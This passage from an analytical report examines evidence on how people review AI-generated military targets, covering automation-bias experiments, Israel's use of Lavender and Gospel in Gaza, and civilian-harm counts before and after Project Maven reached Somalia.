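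The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five practice images measure skill poorly. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time in the long run will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so the adjustment can remove only some of the difference in skill. The groups also differed in sex, with men making up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public. The cadets attended a single American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that these three years matter little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on technological knowledge. That argument is reasonable for identifying aircraft, but less so for how far people trust an AI.

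Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result, but say they cannot prove it. The larger survey, by Horowitz and Kahn, provides some support. They gave each person a score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

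The top of that curve is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching was also not always an error, because the advice was right half the time. Among people who had done badly during practice, the accuracy with which they used the AI's suggestions rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, so knowledge may help people choose which advice to take. Yet when the researchers compared cadets and the public directly, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The West Point experiment therefore gives little evidence that a course on AI would reproduce the cadets' results in another army.

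Cadets were also more sensitive than the public to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. These rates are uncertain because Kahn and colleagues give an average of 6.5 per cent for cadets in the text but 14 per cent in their summary statistics. They interpret the cadets' sensitivity as well-calibrated trust, and in real life a tested system usually does deserve more trust. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. A reviewer who has learned to respect testing will defer more to tested software even when the testers missed a fault, much as the Patriot crews deferred to a computer that the Army had taught them to trust.

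CSET concluded from the example of airliner cockpits that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

### Random advice about whom to kill

People can be much more deferential than either group in the aircraft task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) framed their experiments as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight greyscale images of places for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

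The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with participants at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in a first experiment with 135 people and 67.3 per cent of the time in a second with 423. When it agreed, almost all of them kept their answer. In the first experiment, participants' first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent where the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Since the robot disagreed only half the time, accuracy across all trials fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

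The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box in 65.1 per cent. Targeting software usually looks more like the text box, so its plain appearance is unlikely to do much to stop reviewers from deferring to it.

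Uncertainty had a larger effect. Participants who kept their answer had rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100, while those who switched to the robot's had rated theirs at about 50. In the first experiment, people who switched were no more confident afterwards, which suggests that they deferred without being convinced. In the second, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. By the calculation above, an unsure person who believes this should switch. Participants had no feedback that could show them the robot was guessing, so the experiments show how readily people defer when they cannot judge an adviser's accuracy, but not whether they would keep trusting a machine after watching it fail.

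Participants showed some signs of judgement. They deferred to the machine less often when their first answer had been correct, and less often when that answer had been "civilian" than when it had been "enemy". The second tendency would prevent some wrongful strikes, because a false "enemy" label from the machine had less influence than a false "civilian" one.

People deferred to the adviser less often in the aircraft task. Assuming that the adviser disagreed with them half the time, even the higher of the published switching rates implies that the public changed their answers in at most 46 per cent of disagreements and the cadets in at most 28 per cent. The design of the tasks probably explains much of the difference, since subjects who doubted the label on an aircraft could check its wings and tail against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Holbrook's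 team says that its task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but it does resemble some ground targeting in that the picture alone may not be enough to identify the target.

### Human advice has a similar pull

People also defer to human analysts in this way. West Point cadets switched about as often after advice from a supposed human analyst (6.1 per cent) as after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent). In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people trusted a well-tested human analyst slightly more than a well-tested AI, but trusted an AI still in testing more than a human still in training.

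*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same among people who had worked with their adviser for longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets did command exercises with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

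The commander in that dilemma foresees the deaths, so the result is little evidence about mistaken identity. The experiment also had no group that answered again without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answers anyway. But the result is relevant to a common proposal to replace the machine's recommendation with a human analyst's. If the analyst is as likely to be wrong as the machine, the reviewer may be just as likely to agree with the analyst.

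### Teams compared with their better member

Combining a person with a machine does not reliably give the strengths of both. About two decades ago, researchers tested a rough mock-up of controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. They found a potential for automation bias in retargeting decisions, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. In related work on planning missile strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure but did not clearly change how they solved the problem.

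*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of its better member's results. Teams outperformed their better member when the people were better alone than the AI, but did worse than their better member when the AI was better alone.

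In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely different studies. They had AI agents find and read the 420 papers, and checked small samples of the work by hand. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, compared with 0.64 in 2024) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself.

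These averages suggest that software will often help analysts, and that adding a human may worsen the performance of software that already outperforms the person. They are weak evidence for removing the reviewer, because results varied greatly between experiments and "performance" included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The comparison with the better member also assumes that someone knows which member is better, and an army entering a new war does not. In addition, a reviewer who can only veto the machine's nominations cannot add a wrong target to the list. If that reviewer rejected many valid targets as well as wrong ones, wrongful strikes could fall even while overall performance got worse.

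In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when people and AI divided the work than when both did the same part of it. This exploratory finding does not establish cause, but it fits the Tornado case, in which the crew mostly repeated the computer's own test. Teams whose AI gave explanations also showed larger improvements over people alone. But Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

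### Judging first and approving a queue

In the aircraft task, all participants gave an answer before seeing the advice. A person approving nominations usually sees the nomination first, with its label and perhaps a confidence score, and then looks at the image already knowing what it is supposed to contain.

Disagreeing takes more steps for a reviewer who sees an identification before forming one. A cadet who had answered "friendly" before the AI said "enemy" could disagree simply by keeping that answer. A reviewer who opens a folder labelled "rocket workshop" has to notice something wrong, form another idea of what the building is, and then reject a conclusion that others have already accepted. The reviewers before the Belgrade bombing were in this position.

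The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore probably too low for people approving a queue of targets, though no one has measured by how much. Reviewers of deliberate targets, however, have more time than the cadets had and can ask for new evidence, which the cadets could not do.

Having reviewers judge a target before they see the machine's identification may be a safeguard. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive an AI's recommendation, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. An army could do this by showing the reviewer an unlabelled image and asking what it contains before revealing the AI's nomination. This might work well for gas cylinders that look like rockets. It would do little for a clinic in a former workshop, because a reviewer looking only at the image would just see a building. The extra step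 would also delay every valid nomination.

The cadet experiment did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Subjects who received no advice could not revise their answers, so they gave no second answer to compare with the first. In targeting, such errors could be common. An automatic no-strike alarm might have saved the hospital in Kunduz, but staff who came to depend on one could take the absence of an alarm as proof that a site was unprotected. If the no-strike list was out of date, they would then miss a protected site that they might otherwise have found by checking.

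### Rare errors and serving officers

All the target-identification experiments with AI described here used advice that was wrong about half the time. An army would probably not keep using software that inaccurate. People may also become less careful as a machine becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found significantly more automation-bias errors among people whose aid was consistently very accurate than among those whose aid varied in accuracy. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct nominations in a row may check the next one less carefully than a cadet checks the tenth image in a 12-minute survey.

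One practical reason to make advice wrong so often is that it reduces the number of trials needed. To estimate the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, an experimenter needs roughly 385 wrong nominations. That takes 770 trials if half the nominations are wrong, but 7,700 if one in 20 is. More trials are needed if each reviewer handles many nominations, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If each trial uses a real target folder that takes an hour to review, 7,700 trials would take one person several years of working time.

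Serving officers are largely missing from this research. Cadets have military training but have not spent years deciding which reports to believe, and that experience could make officers either harder to mislead or quicker to approve. Paul Lushenko has studied trust in AI and attitudes to it, including in a 2025 experiment in the US military and a 2024 study of cadets conducted with Robert Sparrow. Kahn and colleagues say the military participants in this work trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The 2025 experiment used a conjoint design, in which people rate or choose between descriptions whose details vary at random. This design can show which systems officers say they would trust, but not whether they would spot a wrong target late in a shift.

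Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with non-commissioned officers, other branches and people later in their careers. No published experiment seems to have tested which nominations serving officers reject when a few in a realistic queue are wrong. Such a test would also need one group that worked without the software and another that judged each target before seeing the nomination. Armed forces could run it on old target folders, including some whose errors they discovered only after the strike.

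## What is known about human approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers reviewed many targets nominated by software during the war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with very heavy bombing. Brumfiel reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that the IDF had hit more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. Software had nominated many of these targets. Most of what is known about the people who approved them comes from officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and from the military's replies.

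### From a score to a strike

The IDF used a program called Lavender to rate people. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, revealed the program in April 2024 in their investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024). Officers they interviewed said Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Its developers had trained it on data about known members to find people with similar characteristics. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a score, as could changing phones or addresses often. An officer quoted in Associated Press' *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare* said family ties to a militant and intercepted calls also counted.

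Someone had to set the Lavender score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the list of potential targets had 37,000 names at its longest. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender also flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation, Dwoskin (2024) describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. They search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. An analyst vets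 each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

Striking a person on Lavender's list reportedly took several more steps. An officer checked the name. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man seemed to have entered his family's home. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside. If the estimate was within the permitted limit, officers chose a bomb and the air force attacked, sometimes hours later.

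### Twenty seconds and ten per cent

The Lavender investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to select targets. They said that about two weeks into the war, the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was male, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. One of the officers, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and could usually tell the target's sex from the voice. A separate step covered the expected harm to bystanders.

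This check for a male voice would catch a militant's wife who was using his phone. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could not catch any wrongly listed man, even if B. had spent five minutes on it.

The error rate of about 10 per cent came from a test the military ran before it approved the lists. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender, and found that the system had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so sampling error is not the main problem with the figure.

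A bigger problem is how the staff who checked the sample defined a correct result. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, so many people were affiliated with it without being fighters. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally broad definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. +972 also describes the other 10 per cent as people outside the military wing, which implies a narrower definition, but its account does not make clear which definition the staff used.

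The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 10 per cent of them are not militants. Officers then lower the threshold, which adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 30 per cent of these additions are not militants. The list now has 7,100 wrong names out of 37,000, or 19 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent measured at the old threshold, even though the software is the same.

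The sample also didn't measure whether the military had linked each man to the right house, whether he would be there when the bomb fell, or who else would be. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700, but this can't be converted into a number of wrongful strikes because nobody has published how many people on the list the military attacked.

The officers disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the military began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later. If E. is right, relatively few strikes may have followed the automatic approvals.

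B. also defended the method, saying that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since anger can distort a reviewer's judgement but not an algorithm's score. However, there is no human error rate to compare with Lavender's, because in earlier wars officers listed only a few dozen senior commanders, each after a long investigation, and did not routinely track junior members.

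### The military's account

The IDF says its analysts do much more than this. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each target.

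The denial that the software makes predictions is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Colonel Yoav", the head of an Israeli military AI centre, described a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said that officers ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Officers who spoke to the Associated Press and The Washington Post also described Lavender's scores.

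The statement about analysts is harder to test because it mainly concerns what the directives require. Officers may have skipped a required examination on their own, or their superiors may have told them to skip it. The sources said that the military had authorised the shortcut, which is a more serious claim than carelessness by individuals. No order authorising it is public.

### The Washington Post's account

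The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They described a target centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock and where vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite this investigation in a footnote and call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

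The investigation supports only part of that conclusion. Two people told The Washington Post that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, the same check B. described.

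The reported times may differ because they describe different work. The range of three minutes to five hours covers buildings as well as people, and presumably senior commanders as well as junior members. B.'s 20 seconds covered one check on junior men. Practice could also have varied between units and from week to week. "Likely incorrect" is therefore too strong if it means nobody approved a target in seconds, but it is a fair warning against treating 20 seconds as usual for every target in Gaza. The point about commanders fits both accounts, since people chose the threshold and the number of sources.

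| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The IDF used Lavender and Gospel in its targeting work | Agreed | Officers' accounts and military statements |
| The rules required a person to approve each target | Agreed | The dispute is over what that person examined |
| Lavender scored people as likely militants | Contested | Officers in three investigations say so; the IDF calls it a database |
| For some targets, the only check on identity was sex | Contested | Sources for +972 and The Washington Post say so; IDF directives require more |
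| Review took about 20 seconds | Contested | One officer's account of his own work |
| About 10 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong | Outsiders cannot check it | The IDF has not published the sample |
| How many wrongly listed people died | Outsiders cannot check it | No strike-by-strike records are public |

Most of the three investigations' sources were anonymous, and the same officer may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the agreement between the investigations is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were known to be different people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy as the systems' main purpose.

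### Evidence available to reviewers

Even a careful commander may have lacked the information to judge a nomination, because he could not decide how far to trust an algorithm without knowing when he was relying on one. According to The Washington Post, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but a former senior official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew which it was.

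Some of the underlying data was also wrong. An internal audit found that Arabic-processing software made errors with slang. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The IDF said an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. Listening to the original recording was an extra step that a hurried reviewer could skip unless someone enforced the rule.

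The same officer gave a rare example of a reviewer catching an error. The system had marked high school students as potential militants because of a spreadsheet titled "finals", which was a list of at least 1,000 exam candidates. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in several people's files. He noticed the mistake because he opened the file and read it. A reviewer who checked only that each student was male would have approved all the boys.

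There is very little public evidence on whether people would have done better without the software. Two people told The Washington Post that an audit of one language-processing tool had found it less accurate than a human officer would have been. The tool was one component among many, so the result cannot be extended to Lavender as a whole.

### Three causes of civilian death

Public debate often blames Lavender's errors for deaths that had other causes. Some people died because the military mistook them for militants. Others died because it accepted their deaths in order to kill someone it had identified correctly. The decision to attack men in their homes increased both kinds of death because it exposed their families to the same strikes.

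Two of +972's sources said the military permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. One source, B., said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again. The military reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a few senior commanders. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. An American general who helped direct the air war against Islamic State said the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a low-level commander. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

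A limit on civilian deaths per strike can save many more civilians than correcting misidentifications. An officer called A. gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the air force bombed 100 such houses, and in ten of them the man was not a militant, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians, counting the ten misidentified men. A reviewer who caught every wrong name would prevent ten strikes and 110 of those deaths, or 11 per cent. The other 900 civilians would still die in strikes that are not wrongful in the sense used here. A limit of five civilian deaths would rule out all 100 strikes, provided that planners counted the occupants correctly, but it would also spare the 90 militants, at least until they left home. B. complained that the limit of five made it very hard to attack when whole families were at home.

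Under the reported rules, a reviewer had no grounds to reject a strike on a real militant if the expected civilian deaths were within the limit. One source said that officers did not weigh each junior target's importance against the harm. According to the IDF, a commander could and should have refused an excessive attack. In either case, better identification would not have saved the civilians killed in strikes on real militants, but commanders could have saved many of them by lowering the limit.

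The limit also depended on an often crude estimate of who was inside. According to the later part of the +972 article, which Transcend republished, the software reduced the number of pre-war residents by the share of people who had supposedly left the neighbourhood. If half had left, it counted a house of ten as a house of five. That could be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house, if all ten had stayed or other families had moved in. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

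The Washington Post describes a similar method for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people remained in a district from the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower, and divided this by the usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The method did not count people whose phones were switched off or children who had none. If half the residents had stayed and only half of those had working phones, the screen would have shown 25 per cent and green. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise found that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who saw only the colour could not have corrected such an undercount, though telephoning the building might have made that possible.

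An officer approving an individual target had no say in the general decision to attack suspected militants at home. Several officers told +972 Magazine that the military attacked them there partly because its surveillance systems could easily link people to houses. They also said that it used unguided bombs on junior targets to save more expensive ones, which usually meant destroying the whole house. The IDF replied that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that it took civilians into account when choosing them.

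Such an officer could sometimes have prevented an attack on a house that the target had left. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. The strike was wrongful even if the man was a militant, because the building was a target only while he was in it. Checking his location again just before the attack might have prevented it. Officers said they sometimes made this check and sometimes relied on the target having been there in the previous few hours.

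### Findings since 2025

In February 2025 the Associated Press published an account drawing on six current and former members of the Israeli military. Mimran told its reporters that it had once taken up to 20 people a day or more to review and approve a single air strike, and that with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. He thought some reviewers might be lazy and others afraid to go against the machine and be wrong. The figures measure output, so they do not show that each review got worse, though it would be surprising if reviewers kept up the same scrutiny after such an increase.

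The reporters also investigated a strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. A source familiar with the strike confirmed it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had probably helped pinpoint a house, and other intelligence could have placed a suspect there. After a car left, the officer said, people would have decided to attack. The software could have chosen the wrong house, or people could have followed the wrong car. The IDF denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Without the target file, nobody outside the military can tell which error a reviewer could have caught.

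Microsoft has acknowledged supplying AI to the Israeli military during the war but denied that it was used to harm people in Gaza, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. An OECD incident entry, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance and Targeting* (2025), links millions of intercepted calls stored on the company's servers to air strikes, but its summary is AI-generated and needs to be checked against other sources. Neither account describes what reviewers did with the intelligence.

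The most important leak was a classified Israeli list of Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, reported in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. By May 2025, intelligence officials had marked about 8,900 of those members as dead or probably dead, when the total death toll in Gaza was about 53,000. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 per cent of the dead.

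That percentage could be too low or too high. Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza* reports that officials had marked 1,570 of the fighters as only "probably dead". If all of these were alive, the civilian share would be 86 per cent. The list could also have missed some dead fighters, especially since +972's sources said the military had stopped checking whether strikes on junior targets had killed them. With 5,000 more dead fighters, the civilian share would fall to 74 per cent.

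None of these figures is an error rate for Lavender or its reviewers. The 53,000 include people killed by ground troops and in strikes that did not involve Lavender. They also include bystanders whose deaths commanders had foreseen and accepted. A civilian whom the military mistook for a fighter might even appear on the list as a dead fighter, if officials used the same mistaken intelligence to update it.

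Data from the conflict monitor ACLED indicate that about 15 of every 16 people killed after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025 were civilians, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). By April 2024, +972's sources said the military had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes. If that was still true a year later, quick approval of Lavender's names cannot explain most of the later deaths.

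South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice has raised the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. The court does not appear to have ruled on that question by early October 2026, and no official inquiry seems to have published Lavender's test results or a log of nominations that reviewers rejected.

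## Did civilian harm fall when the United States brought AI into targeting?

The US campaign in Somalia allows a better comparison of targeting with and without AI than Gaza, where Israel changed its rules along with its tools after 7 October 2023. The US military introduced AI in Somalia in a known month, partway through a long campaign, and Airwars counted reported civilian deaths before and after. Those deaths rose, both in total and per strike, but the rise per strike is small enough to be chance, and the Trump administration loosened the rules for attacks in the same year. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used much more developed software and hit a school on the first day.

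### What Maven does

Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that the Pentagon has been working on Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, since 2017. The name refers to both image-recognition software and a planning program called the Maven Smart System.

Contractors trained the image-recognition algorithms on drone video and satellite pictures. The military then ran the algorithms on incoming footage to mark vehicles, people and other objects. A mark can draw an analyst's attention to a truck she has overlooked, though according to Manson, the first models were unreliable even at that in unfamiliar terrain. The mark does not identify who is in the truck, so a person has to judge that, often from the same video.

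The Maven Smart System combines many sources of data on one screen. Staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Google was the Pentagon's first partner on Maven but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over.

By 2026 US Central Command was also using Claude, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, inside the Smart System. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is one part of a larger program, not the targeting system itself. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Decoder. Reviewing such a suggestion is different from reviewing a mark on a video, because the suggested place already has a label and a position in a queue.

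Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Pentagon officials have repeatedly said the same about the department's AI. No public evidence from Iran contradicts this claim, but the claim gives little idea of how many errors the approvers could have caught.

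### Somalia before and after December 2017

By 2017 US drones and special forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, and other insurgents in Somalia for more than a decade. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's reporting, the military brought Maven's image recognition to Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used, in December of that year. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

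The US news site The Intercept also published the investigation. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The deaths per strike and the last row are calculated from those counts.

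| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Number of strikes this implies | about 9 | at least 31 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose by a factor of 2.4. If the later strikes had killed civilians at the earlier rate, they would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. If Maven led to more strikes, it contributed to some of those 35 deaths. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

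The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 per cent (9 of 64) to just over 20 per cent (31 of 153). If the risk had been the same throughout, at 18 per cent (40 of 217), a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur slightly more than a quarter of the time (*z* = 1.07, *p* = 0.28). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. "More than 1 in 5" could mean a few more than 31 strikes, but Airwars would have needed to record about 41, or more than one in four, for the increase to be statistically significant.

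Deaths per strike rose by 32 per cent, but this is even weaker evidence, because a single strike can kill many people. If one or two strikes caused the 19 additional deaths, the rest of the campaign was no deadlier per strike than before.

The same figures also do little to support the case for Maven. If the software had halved the risk and nothing else had changed, about 11 of the 153 later strikes would have harmed civilians, but Airwars recorded nearly three times as many.

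### How firm the Somalia counts are

The Intercept (2020) explained that Airwars built its Somalia database from official statements, local and international news, social media and documents that journalists had obtained through information requests. Part of the rise after 2017 may come from better coverage, since an escalating air war tends to attract attention.

The comparison also seems to include some weaker reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a summary of the campaign since 2007, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that Airwars grades as fair or that US forces have confirmed, and 244 to 407 when every local allegation is included. The two periods around Maven's arrival cover only four years but have a minimum of 104 deaths, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. Unless Airwars has since regraded its cases, the comparison must therefore include allegations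 that are neither graded as fair nor confirmed. These may well be true, but the comparison would be more convincing if the stronger reports alone showed the same pattern.

US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. In 2018, the first full year with Maven, US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties there and judged two credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting every military-age man it killed as a combatant. If so, a count of its mistakes would leave out nearly all misidentified men.

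### Looser rules and more strikes

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also relied more on private contractors.

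A person still approved each strike, but that person could now be more junior and had a weaker standard to apply. Either change could raise the share of strikes that harmed civilians, even if the software made no difference. Because the designation came before December 2017, some of the strikes in the "before" column also took place under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

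The number of strikes also seems to have been rising before Maven. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, a US site that covers the military. If the count of 64 strikes in the two years before Maven uses the same definition, about 45 of them happened in 2017 or in the last weeks of 2015. Most were probably in 2017, so the pace would have more than doubled within a year, without AI. Strikes averaged 76 a year in the two years after Maven arrived.

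Later figures support the same conclusion. The think tank New America counted 48 US strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. Strikes fell by three quarters under Biden even though the Pentagon kept developing Maven, then rose to at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Presidential policy explains these changes much better than the arrival of software does.

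The looser rules could equally have masked a benefit from Maven. Suppose the rules alone would have doubled the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 14 to 28 per cent, and Maven then prevented a quarter of that harm. The share would be 21 per cent, about what Airwars recorded. It could also have risen to about that level if the rules had made no difference and Maven had made targeting worse.

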